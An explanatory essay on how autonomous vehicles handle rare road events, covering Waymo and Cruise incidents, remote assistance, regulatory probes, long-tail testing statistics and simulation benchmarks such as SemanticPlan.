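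Waymo calls this model NIEON, for a driver who is not impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains how Waymo sets the model's response time. Researchers studied real drivers who were watching the road when a conflict arose, and fitted a straight line relating their response times to ramp-up time, which is roughly how long the danger takes to become obvious. Drivers respond faster to sudden dangers. Waymo can shift the line to represent drivers with slower or faster responses, and it uses faster responses for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles. After the response time, the simulated driver brakes with steadily increasing force up to a maximum, according to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023).

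The 14 mph figure is plausible, though Waymo's post doesn't show the calculation. Under steady braking, the square of the speed falls in proportion to the distance braked. It fell by 17² − 6², or 253, for the car and by 17² − 14², or 93, for the simulated driver. If both braked at 7 m/s², the driver would have started about 0.3 seconds after the car, which is a believable gap between a fast computer and an attentive person.

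It is harder to say whether the car should have been going 17 mph. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet before the point of impact. Braking had reduced the square of the car's speed by 253. Since 15² is only 225, the same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car going 15 mph. The girl came from the car's left and its front right corner hit her, so she had nearly crossed its path. A slightly slower car might have missed her even without stopping.

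NIEON doesn't resolve this question because Waymo designed the test to measure how a driver responds to a conflict that someone else has started. In the comparison, the human appears to be driving at the same 17 mph as the car. If the car reacted in 0.3 seconds and the human would have taken 0.6, a human driving at about 13 mph or less would have stopped in time, while one driving at the 25 mph limit would have hit the girl before braking. The answer therefore depends on how fast a careful driver would have been going before she appeared, and both speeds are plausible for human drivers outside a school.

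A driver who expected children might also have reacted sooner. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) used data from a Canadian simulator study in which 52 people each faced three sudden conflicts at junctions. It kept only each person's first response, because response times and collision rates changed significantly once people anticipated the conflict. A queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time could create a similar expectation.

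Five days after the collision, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby (*ODI Resume*, 2026). The agency planned to examine how the system is meant to behave in and around school zones, including whether it keeps to posted speed limits. It has also asked Waymo how its cars detect children and groups of children.

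Neither federal agency appears to have reached a conclusion. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the collision investigation as ongoing, and The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report from November, mentions NHTSA's investigation but gives no outcome.

### Braking or swerving for an animal

A car that can't stop in time for an animal might still be able to steer around it. At higher speeds, swerving takes less distance than braking. Moving 2 metres sideways at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds, ignoring the time needed to straighten up. At 45 km/h the car travels about 11 metres in that time, the same as its braking distance at 7 m/s². At 100 km/h it would need about 25 metres to swerve and 55 metres to brake.

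Braking in lane is still usually the better choice. It makes a collision less severe even when it doesn't prevent one, whereas a car that swerves can hit a tree or an oncoming vehicle at nearly full speed. Swerving also relies more on prediction, because the animal may run the same way as the car. And tyres have limited grip, so a car that turns hard has less left for braking.

RSS permits a swerve only if it breaks none of the car's duties towards others and would avoid a collision if the other road user carried on as before. That assumption is reasonable for a car drifting out of its lane but poor for a squirrel. Hitting a very large animal, such as a moose, can kill the people in the car, so swerving into a lane that the sensors show to be empty may be safer.

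Hard braking puts the people behind at risk. Suppose two cars are driving at 30 mph, one second apart, and the one in front brakes at 7 m/s² for a duck. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then also brakes at 7 m/s², he hits the stationary car at about 22 mph. If the front car brakes at 4 m/s² instead and the driver behind still brakes at 7 m/s², he stops about 3 metres short of the front car, but the front car needs nearly 10 metres more to stop.

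The law often blames the driver behind for a rear-end collision, but that doesn't protect the passengers in either car. A driving system has an advantage because its sensors can measure the gap behind it before it chooses how hard to brake. If a child is in the road, it should brake as hard as it can, whatever is following. If a duck is in the road and a lorry is close behind, a system that ranks people above animals should brake only as hard as the lorry driver can match, even if that means hitting the duck.

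## When is stopping the wrong response, and what gets the car moving again?

A car that has stopped is no longer a danger to the child or duck in front of it, but it may be blocking an ambulance. If it has no driver, nobody aboard can move it.

### The minimal risk condition

SAE International, an engineering association, publishes J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation. The 2021 edition defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that a person or a driving system may bring a vehicle to, to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The standard allows the car to stop in its current lane or make a longer manoeuvre to get out of traffic.

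The definition covers only the risk of a crash, so a car can satisfy it while holding up a fire engine or stranding a passenger on a street she wants to leave. Stopping may not even minimize the crash risk once other people are included. Suppose, with invented figures, that driving on would have meant a 1-in-10,000 chance of a collision. The car instead stops in its lane for five minutes, and fifty drivers pull into the oncoming lane to pass it. If each of them has a 1-in-100,000 chance of a crash, the stop has created a 1-in-2,000 risk, five times the risk it avoided.

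The J3016 standard sets no minimum requirement for where or how the car stops. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, wrote in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he had been pushing for four years to add one. He says that a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for help, when a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs at level 3, where a person must be ready to take over. A level 4 system has to cope by itself. Relabelling the car would make it harder for a company to count such a stop as a success, though it wouldn't clear the lane.

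### The freezing robot problem

A cautious planner may also stop because it rates no movement as safe. Trautman and Krause called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), a paper about robots in dense crowds. The further ahead the software predicts, the larger the area in which each person might be. Eventually these areas cover every route, and the robot stands still or makes pointless detours.

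Suppose each pedestrian near a car independently has a 5% chance of blocking its path. The path has a 95% chance of being clear with one pedestrian, about 36% (0.95²⁰) with 20, and about 5% with 60.

Predicting each person more accurately may not help. Trautman and Krause pointed out that in a dense enough crowd, even perfect knowledge of where everyone would walk if the robot weren't there can leave no gap. People get through crowds because others make room for them. Trautman and Krause therefore predicted the robot's path and everyone else's together:

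p(r, f₁, …, fₙ) ∝ ψ(r, f₁, …, fₙ) × p(r) × p(f₁) × … × p(fₙ)

Here r is the robot's path, fᵢ is the path of person i, p(fᵢ) is the prediction for that person alone, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The factor ψ is near 0 if any two paths come too close and near 1 if they all stay apart. Combinations of paths in which somebody steps aside therefore keep most of their probability, and the robot follows its path from the most probable combination. In a 2015 follow-up with 488 runs in real crowds, Trautman, Krause and two colleagues found that a planner without a model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best planner.

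The danger of ψ is that it assumes collisions are improbable. Suppose 95% of people are watching the car and make room 99% of the time, while the other 5% aren't looking and never make room. The chance that a given person fails to make room is then about 6%, but a model that treats everyone as attentive would put it at 1%. For a woman watching a duck instead of the car, the chance could be close to 100%. Google's car made this kind of mistake in 2016, when it expected the bus to make room. A safer method, similar to contingency planning, is to edge forward slowly enough to stop and continue only if the other person makes room.

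### What remote staff do

When a driverless car can't resolve a situation, it can ask a person. Waymo describes this process in *Fleet response* (2024) and in its letter of 17 February 2026 to Senator Edward Markey, which his office published (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

The driving system sends a request for help when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed. Nobody at Waymo monitors the cars for trouble, so a car that doesn't register anything odd sends no request. That may have been the case with KitKat.

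Waymo's system then matches the request with an available staff member certified for that type of question. The staff member can watch live video from the car's outside cameras, see a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and rewind the recording.

Staff mostly answer questions sent by the car, such as which lane an unusual row of cones closes. They can also request that the car use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. In one of Waymo's examples, staff guided a car into a private driveway, which it would normally avoid, to let a truck through a narrow street.

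The driving system stays in control and may reject advice from remote staff. It also keeps working on the problem while it waits for an answer, and Waymo told Senator Edward J. Markey's office that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. If a car still can't continue, roadside staff may have to drive it away. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of that February it had never used the tool outside training. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car themselves at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Markey office's report on seven companies.

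### Delay and wrong advice

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the median one-way transmission delay as about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines. Markey's office argued that the longer delay could make advice out of date. That delay seems minor compared with the time a person needs to think. At 25 mph, a car travels less than 3 metres in 250 milliseconds, but about 56 metres while someone spends five seconds looking at the video and answering. Waymo accepts that staff can't help a car avoid an imminent collision, and leaves that to the driving system. Waymo says that if the connection fails, the car can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to park.

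Wrong advice from remote staff is a bigger concern. All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous guidance. That is believable when the car's sensors can detect the danger, and one of Waymo's videos shows a car delaying a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. But a car often requests help because its own software can't resolve the situation, and then it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. Markey's office cited an NTSB investigation of a Waymo that relied on incorrect information from remote staff and passed a school bus with its stop sign out.

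None of the seven companies would disclose how often staff intervene. Waymo argued that the number of requests isn't material because the cars resolve most of them without help. That is a good reason to publish both the number of requests and the number that staff answered. On 31 March 2026, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' use of remote assistance, though he accepted that it was not inherently unsafe and might be an important backup.

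### Stopping too readily

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Torres (2025) reported that videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm this. Waymo had introduced the check as a precaution when its service was much smaller. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and told the cars to pull over and park.

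A simple model shows how such a backlog can grow. Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Suppose 800 cars are on the road in the blackout, and each needs a confirmation after every four minutes of driving. If all 70 staff are free to help and each answer takes 30 seconds, they can answer 140 requests a minute, enough to keep 140 × 4, or 560, cars moving. At any given moment, the other 240 cars are waiting, and each wait lasts about 1.7 minutes.

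If the jams make the scenes harder to judge and each answer takes a minute, the staff can keep only 280 cars moving. The other 520 wait more than seven minutes each. But if the cars sent half as many requests and answers still took 30 seconds, the same staff could handle them all with time to spare.

Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith had suggested that the wireless network might have failed, the cars rejected all the advice, or Waymo managed the queue of requests badly. Waymo's account best fits an overloaded queue. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff who treated each car separately could have answered a request from a car that had no room to move. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of self-driving cars, made a similar point about scale in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*: "If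 you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem."

Missy Cummings argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative, asked at a January conference for the number of stalled cars and a timeline, declined to give them, citing trade secrets. Without the number of stalled cars, no one can calculate a failure rate from the 7,000 successful crossings.

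Waymo's managers later told a city hearing that they could now notify the whole fleet of a regional power cut, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This should prevent a repeat of the backlog, but it also removes a human check, so the cars must handle dark junctions correctly on their own. It also addresses only surges caused by power cuts. An earthquake or a large evacuation could lead thousands of cars to request help with many different problems at once.

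### Failing to stop

On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people went to San Francisco's waterfront for a fireworks show. Citing the New York Times, Small (2026) reports in *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* that at least two Waymo cars drove over exploding fireworks and one of them caught fire. Rose Peterson, a passenger in one of the two cars, said it smelled as if it was on fire before it stalled at the next intersection. Waymo cars also blocked intersections as the crowd went home, and some people sat behind them for more than three hours.

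Peterson's car made two opposite errors within a block or so. It kept going when it should have stopped short of the firework, then stopped where it was in the way. Making the cars more cautious in general might have prevented the first error but would probably have made the jams worse.

Size may explain the first error. A firework on the ground may be no bigger than a drink can, and a planner that brakes only for objects large enough to damage the car or hurt someone would drive over it. The signs of danger are the sparks and people standing well back from an otherwise empty patch of road.

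### Choosing the wrong move after a stop

The worst known case happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still beneath it, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

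Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to reconstruct the crash. In a report that Cruise released in January 2024, Exponent found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to pull over after those. The software had also lost track of the woman, although a side camera showed her legs from the impact until the final stop.

Here the car tried to pull over to reach a minimal risk condition, which did more harm than staying put would have done. Pulling over is often sensible after a minor side impact, because a car that stays in its lane may cause a second crash. But this car's records held enough information to suggest that moving would be more harmful. If a pedestrian is directly ahead before an impact and the sensors can't find her afterwards, she is probably under the car.

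California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, in part because it said the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a crash, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024.

Less severe versions of this error have continued. In November 2026 Waymo issued a recall over a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the car followed the officer's directions until something hid the officer from view. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, citing Waymo's filing, dates the crash to 8 May and says the officer had waved the car to a stop. Cross-traffic then blocked the car's view, the intersection looked clear, and the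 car rolled forward into another vehicle.

NHTSA is also examining whether Waymo fixed a defect that let its cars pass stopped school buses after slowing or stopping. The Straits Times reported that one car in Austin stopped briefly, then set off while a student was crossing. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. In both this case and the officer's case, the car was right to stop but started moving again too soon.

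### The regulator's letter

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless systems about what he called a clear pattern of interference with police and other first responders. NHTSA (2026) had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" and called the failures a "functional insufficiency", a term safety engineers use when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough.

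During the response to a mass shooting in Austin that March, a police officer had to get into a Waymo that was in the way and drive it away, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

Morrison's argument about edge cases is convincing. Emergency scenes all differ in detail, but every large city has them daily, and flares and cones exist to make them easy to recognise, so a developer can't claim surprise at the whole category. The duck chase is a much better example of an edge case.

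Waymo's main defence that summer was that such incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. It told CNN this in June, and said it had more than halved the emergency calls it made about passengers, according to *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026). In August, Small's article contrasted Morrison's letter with Waymo's claim that its cars cause 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. The letter and the claim could both be right, because a crash rate doesn't include the time an ambulance loses behind a stationary car.

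Morrison told developers to put the problem first and promised to schedule meetings with them by the end of July. On 30 July, NHTSA opened a public docket to help it write new guidance on topics including emergency responders and remote assistance. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) also describes a bill in Congress that would require emergency hotlines, agreed procedures with responders, and geofencing, which lets officials close an area to driverless cars.

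The problem continued into the autumn. On 14 September, an empty Waymo got into a standoff with a fire engine trying to enter a hotel driveway, according to AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck*. Waymo finished updating its cars' response to manual traffic control on 6 November. The recall covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. That month, California barred Waymo from its freeways after cars entered active construction zones, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide.

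### People who block the car, and people who want to warn it

Pedestrians can trap a car that always stops for them by standing in front of it. In San Francisco, two men stood in front of a Waymo and asked the woman inside for her number while she told them to move, according to 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic*. Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, had modelled such encounters as a game of chicken. Someone who steps in front of a human driver takes the risk that the driver is distracted or angry, but that risk nearly disappears with a car that reliably stops.

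When men block a self-driving car to harass its passenger, stopping leaves her stuck with them. Developers can't fix this by making the car push forward, because the next person in its way may have fallen over or be trying to protect a child under the wheels. The car could reverse or go around if there is room. Otherwise, remote staff can talk to the passenger and call the police, but she could be stuck there for several minutes.

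Standing in front of the car is also the surest way for a bystander to protect someone. If Meg Brigman had stayed in front of the car, it probably would not have run over KitKat, but she had no quick way to tell it why it should wait. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars, and a hotline would help them further, but passers-by have no such training. A microphone and a button that connected them to remote staff could help. People would certainly misuse the button, and in a power cut it would add to the queue for remote staff, but a false report usually causes only a short delay.

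### Before the car sets off again

The car first needs to record why it stopped, and it should keep that record until it has evidence that the reason is gone. Losing sight of an officer behind a truck is not evidence that the officer has released traffic. Suppose officers hold traffic for 30 seconds on average and are equally likely to release it at any moment. If the truck hides the officer for two seconds, the chance that the hold ended in that time is only about 6%.

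Next, the car has to account for every person and animal that was close to it, including any it last detected near its wheels. If it can't account for one, it should stay stopped and request help.

The car also needs room to finish the move. A car that starts across a junction and then stops for a fire hose may be more of an obstruction than it was before. Remote staff who can follow several cars at once may judge this better than any one car can.

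The car can often move on without understanding the scene. If it needs four seconds to pass the woman in the wheelchair, and she moves at 1.5 metres per second, she can cover 6 metres in that time. Once she and the duck are both well over 6 metres from the car's path, the car can leave without knowing whether the chase is over, provided neither speeds up much. A duck can fly, so the car has to give it a larger margin or pass slowly enough to stop.

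This test works only for things the car can locate. The car could not have relied on it to decide whether to leave while KitKat was underneath, and remote staff looking through the outside cameras might not have found him either. Brigman knew where he was and could have said so if anyone had asked her.

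## Can enough real or simulated driving cover the rare events?

After a collision, developers usually study the recording, change the software and check that the new version handles the same scene. Uber did this after the crash in Tempe, and Avride used simulation to replay its collision with the duck. Whether repeating this process enough times can prepare a car for rare events in general depends on how many kinds there are and how rare each one is.

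### The heavy-tail argument

In a NASA workshop talk, *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary worlds in which a car meets unsafe surprises equally often. The distances in the table are one hundredth of his, which doesn't affect the result.

| | World A | World B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kinds of hazard | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | Once per million miles | Once per billion miles |
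| How often any hazard occurs | Once per 10,000 miles | Once per 10,000 miles |
| Hazards met in 10 million test miles | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds met at least once | Nearly all 100 | About 995 |
| Hazard rate after fixing every kind met | Almost zero | Once per 10,100 miles |

If a hazard occurs at random once every m miles on average, the chance of meeting it at least once in T miles is 1 − e^(−T/m). After 10 million miles, that chance is 99.995% for each hazard in world A and just under 1% for each hazard in world B. The engineers in world B have made their car about 1% safer by fixing a thousand problems.

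The real world is probably a mixture of worlds A and B. If half of all hazards come from common kinds, as in world A, and half from very rare kinds, as in world B, the first 10 million miles of testing and fixing cut the hazard rate in half. The next 10 million cut it by only another 1%. Early progress would therefore be a poor guide to later progress.

Very long tests do help. In world B, a fleet would meet half of the hazards in about 690 million miles and 90% of them in 2.3 billion. It would have met about 24% in Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles.

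These figures depend on every fix working and no new hazards appearing. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, doubts both assumptions. He cites a March 2026 Wired report about a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that end-to-end models, in which one neural network turns sensor data directly into a planned path, are harder to correct once they have learned something bad. He thinks catching enough rare events to make the remaining risk acceptable is at least a decade away, if it is possible.

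The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't establish whether rare driving events follow a heavy-tailed distribution. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his own slide.

### Estimating the share of new events

A developer can get some idea from a log of odd events. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method that he credited to Alan Turing, his wartime colleague in codebreaking. If a log contains N events, and n₁ of them are the only one of their kind, then the Good–Turing estimate is

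chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ n₁/N

If 300 of 1,000 logged events are each the only one of their kind, the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is about 30%. Any of the logged events could have happened last, and it would have been new then only if the log contained no other event of its kind. That is true of 300 of the 1,000.

The estimate distinguishes Koopman's two worlds even though both produce about 1,000 events in 10 million miles. In world A, nearly every kind of event appears several times, so the estimate is close to zero. In world B, about 990 of the events are the only one of their kind, so the estimate is 99%, which matches the share of hazards the fleet has yet to meet.

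The method assumes that future events come from the same mix as the logged ones and occur independently. A log from Phoenix is a poor guide to London, where Waymo plans to operate, and one street parade can produce a dozen related events in an hour. The log also has to be complete, but if a car never detects a cat under its bumper, the event may not be logged.

The result also depends on how people sort events into kinds. The duck chase is one of many similar events if the label is "animal in the road", but it is unique if the label is "wheelchair user chasing a duck with a broom". If the labels are detailed enough, every event is new. It makes more sense to group two events only if the car should behave the same way in both.

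A self-driving car may have to make fine distinctions. Koopman describes a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign and a road worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole. The car should stop in both cases. It can go once the pedestrian is out of the way, but it must wait for the worker to turn the sign round.

Finally, the estimate doesn't measure how serious the new events will be. Koopman compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. The odds of winning the Powerball jackpot are 1 in 292 million, so someone who studied the results of a million tickets would almost certainly find no example of the most important outcome.

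Robotaxi companies do not appear to publish logs sorted in this way, so outsiders can't do the calculation for a real fleet.

### What Waymo's average can establish

Companies publish average crash rates. Waymo, for example, compares the crash rate over its 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta up to June 2026 with the rate for human drivers in the same areas.

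| Type of crash | Difference from human drivers | Fewer crashes than expected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 95% lower | 55 |
| Any injury | 82% lower | 841 |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 82% lower | 357 |
| Pedestrian injured | 93% lower | 87 |
| Cyclist injured | 86% lower | 56 |

In September 2026 Waymo called the data "unequivocal". The 95% reduction comes from about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. A count of 3 could easily have been higher or lower by chance, but allowing for that still gives a reduction of roughly 85% to 99%. This range ignores any uncertainty in the human rate.

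The human rate is less certain than that. Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but not for the time of day. The comparison excludes freeways and includes almost no driving in snow. On the other hand, Waymo doesn't correct the human figures for unreported serious crashes, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

Koopman (2023) told Congress that the benchmark of about one death per 100 million miles is an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers. A system can therefore beat it without being as safe as a careful driver.

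Research from outside the company also gives good evidence that Waymo's cars are competent in ordinary traffic. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026) reports that the study by Teoh and colleagues, which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published, also found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other cars 91% less often than human drivers did.

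The 95% overall reduction in serious crashes is much weaker evidence about rare scenes. Suppose the cars met an odd scene every 10,000 miles, or about 27,000 times in all, and all 3 of their serious crashes happened in those scenes. Their rate would be about one serious crash per 9,000 odd scenes. That would be more than five times the human rate if people have one per 50,000, but a ninth of it if people have one per 1,000. The overall reduction would be 95% in either case, because crashes in ordinary traffic make up most of the human total.

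The average does put an upper bound on how much serious harm the cars have done in rare situations so far. But it doesn't show whether they handled those situations well or were lucky, and it leaves out failures that injure nobody, such as blocking an ambulance or killing a pet. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* calls fewer deaths per mile "table stakes" and warns about "risk hot spots" that a good average can hide.

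Even the average death rate takes a long time to measure. The research organisation RAND counted 32,719 deaths on American roads in 2013, or about 1.1 per 100 million miles. At that rate, about three people would die if humans drove Waymo's total mileage, too few for a precise comparison. RAND calculated that measuring a death rate close to the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for 100 cars driving day and night. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion for safety engineers, replied that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could do it in 14 years.

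That reply assumes that all the miles are evidence about the same car. Koopman (2025), in the same discussion, objected that any software update or change in where the cars drive could invalidate earlier experience. His objection is reasonable, but discarding all the old miles after a small update would be too strict. Waymo's figures cover nearly six years of changing software. The company uses them to check its safety work after the fact, and says they are not meant to settle what is safe enough. It decides that in a separate review before it releases new software.

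### How ISO 21448 treats unknown hazards

ISO 21448, a 2022 engineering standard, covers hazards that arise even when no part of the system has broken. It sorts driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The duck chase was unknown to Google's team until the car encountered it, and it would have been hazardous for a car that kept going.

When developers know that a scenario is hazardous, the standard expects them to reduce the risk, for example by changing the software or narrowing the operational design domain, and then to test the result. They also have to search for hazardous scenarios they don't know about, which they can do through long road tests, random variations in simulation and analysis of what goes wrong in service. They can then work on each scenario they find in the same way.

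ISO 21448 requires developers to set a limit for the remaining risk and show that the system probably stays below it, but not to find every unknown hazard. If hazards occur at random, a developer who wants 95% confidence that they occur less than once per 10 million miles needs about 30 million miles of driving without one. A system that averaged one hazard per 10 million miles would have only about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of getting that far without one.

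This test would work even in world B, since it measures the total rate and doesn't require a list of the hazards. But a car that meets a hazard every 10,000 miles would fail almost immediately, and fixing hazards one by one would hardly improve its chances of passing. Strictly, the count also restarts whenever the software changes in a way that could affect the result.

### Staged tests and edited recordings

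Developers can stage rare events on a test track instead of waiting for them on the road. A team that stages 20 unusual scenes a day completes 5,000 in 250 working days. If a fleet met one such scene every 10,000 miles, it would have to drive 50 million miles to meet that many.

According to Waymo's 2015 post, some of Google's staged tests were harder versions of events from the road, such as a car suddenly pulling out of a parking space into the test car's path. The team imagined others, including piles of loose paper thrown into the road. Koopman considers track tests safer than road tests, but expensive and hard to scale up. Simulation is cheaper and scales well, but in his view both methods test only "things you have thought of".

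Recordings of real drives reduce this dependence on imagination. An engineer can take a recording of a cyclist running a red light and vary the cyclist's speed, starting position and timing. With ten values for each, one recording becomes 1,000 scenes. Most will be plausible because they start from something that happened, but all of them still involve a cyclist running a red light.

Editing also creates a technical problem. If the new software brakes earlier than the car did in the recording, the recorded images no longer match the car's position, and the recorded pedestrians don't react to the change. Open-loop testing avoids this by scoring the software's plan against the recording without carrying it out. Closed-loop testing lets the plan change what happens next, so the simulator has to produce new images and, ideally, new reactions.

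*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes how a generative model can do this. A driving model sends its steering and braking to a simulator, which updates the positions of the car and other road users. OmniDreams then generates the camera images the car would record from its new position, and the driving model uses them to choose its next action.

### The Waymo World Model

Waymo (2026) announced its own generative simulator, the Waymo World Model, on 6 February. Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments and was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. The simulator can therefore produce scenes that no Waymo car has recorded, including an elephant in the road, a tornado and a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex.

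Engineers can control the model by describing a scene, the weather or the time of day in words, or by arranging the roads, traffic signals and other road users. They can also change the car's driving actions in a recorded trip, for example to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. If they supply ordinary dashcam or phone video, the model converts it into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

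The model generates both camera images and lidar data. The lidar matters because Waymo's software uses it, but it is harder to get right because web videos contain none. Waymo trained the model further to produce lidar in the format of its own sensors. To simulate an elephant, the model has to combine what it learned about elephants from video with what it learned about lidar from other objects. The result may be accurate, but Waymo's announcement gives no measurements to confirm this.

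The published evidence consists of demonstration clips and interactive 3D views. Waymo gives no error rates, no comparison between simulated and real outcomes, and no figures for how much the simulations improved its cars. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports the company's forecast that the model will help it expand into more markets.

Gizmodo (2026) called the theory sound but noted that world models can still hallucinate. A car could learn the wrong lesson from clips in which a road user vanishes just before a collision. Gizmodo also noted that Waymo's cars had recently hit a cat and a child in situations that are not especially rare. Simulating tornadoes does little to help with such cases, but the same tool could generate thousands of scenes in which a child runs out from behind a parked car.

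Waymo says its software drives billions of miles in virtual worlds. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how varied the worlds are. If a simulator can produce only 1,000 kinds of hazard, even a trillion miles in it won't include any others.

### SemanticPlan

In July 2026, researchers at Tsinghua University and Bosch published a more measurable approach called SemanticPlan (Gu, Yang and colleagues, *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving*). This benchmark takes recorded streets and adds simulated people, animals and vehicles that follow instructions. It has more than 230 scenarios of over 50 types. In one, a dog on a walk chases a squirrel into the lane, and in another, a pedestrian runs into the road after a hat.

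A language model that can interpret images controls each added person. It receives a role, such as the owner of the hat, and a description and picture of the surroundings. Every two seconds it chooses a direction, a speed and sometimes an action such as picking something up. Another neural network turns these choices into realistic movement. In a check of ten scenario types, the added people did what the designers intended 89% of the time.

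The main test multiplies the car's progress along the route by a safety score, which is zero if the car causes a collision and falls if the car leaves the drivable road. The table shows five of the eight planners. None of them had trained on the added scenes.

| Planner | Method | Progress | Safety | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PDM Hybrid | Rules and learning | 0.856 | 0.774 | 0.651 |
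| PDM Closed | Rules | 0.855 | 0.767 | 0.644 |
| PLUTO | Mainly learning | 0.924 | 0.664 | 0.616 |
| IDM | Simple rules | 0.818 | 0.507 | 0.409 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learning | 0.935 | 0.425 | 0.373 |

Diffusion Planner made the most progress but had one of the lowest safety scores, so it often kept going when it should have slowed or stopped. The rule-based PDM Closed did almost as well as the best planner, which suggests that general rules for avoiding objects can also work in unfamiliar scenes. But even the best planner fell 23% short of the maximum safety score.

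These results don't measure how a robotaxi would perform. The planners are research software, and the simulator gives them everyone's position, so they don't have to detect the dog. To save computing time, Gu and colleagues generated the added people's movements in advance for this test, so a pedestrian can't see the car and step back. This probably makes some scenes harder than they would be on a real street.

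A separate test, in which the agents do react, covers scenes that require judgement, such as obeying a police officer, keeping away from a burning vehicle or honking at a cat asleep in the road. Adding a language model to the simple IDM planner raised its overall score from 0.353 to 0.389. A version that could also order the car to stop had far fewer penalties for entering places it should avoid or ignoring police instructions, but it made so little progress that its score fell to 0.309. In 2014, Google's engineers faced the same conflict between caution and getting going again.

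### Can engineers simulate what they can't imagine?

To create SemanticPlan's scenarios, annotators listed about 80 unusual situations from their own driving experience, then removed those that were hard to simulate, such as potholes and snow-covered roads. This method is open to Koopman's objection that simulation tests only what someone has thought of. Such a list can miss events like the duck chase, which Urmson's team had not thought of.

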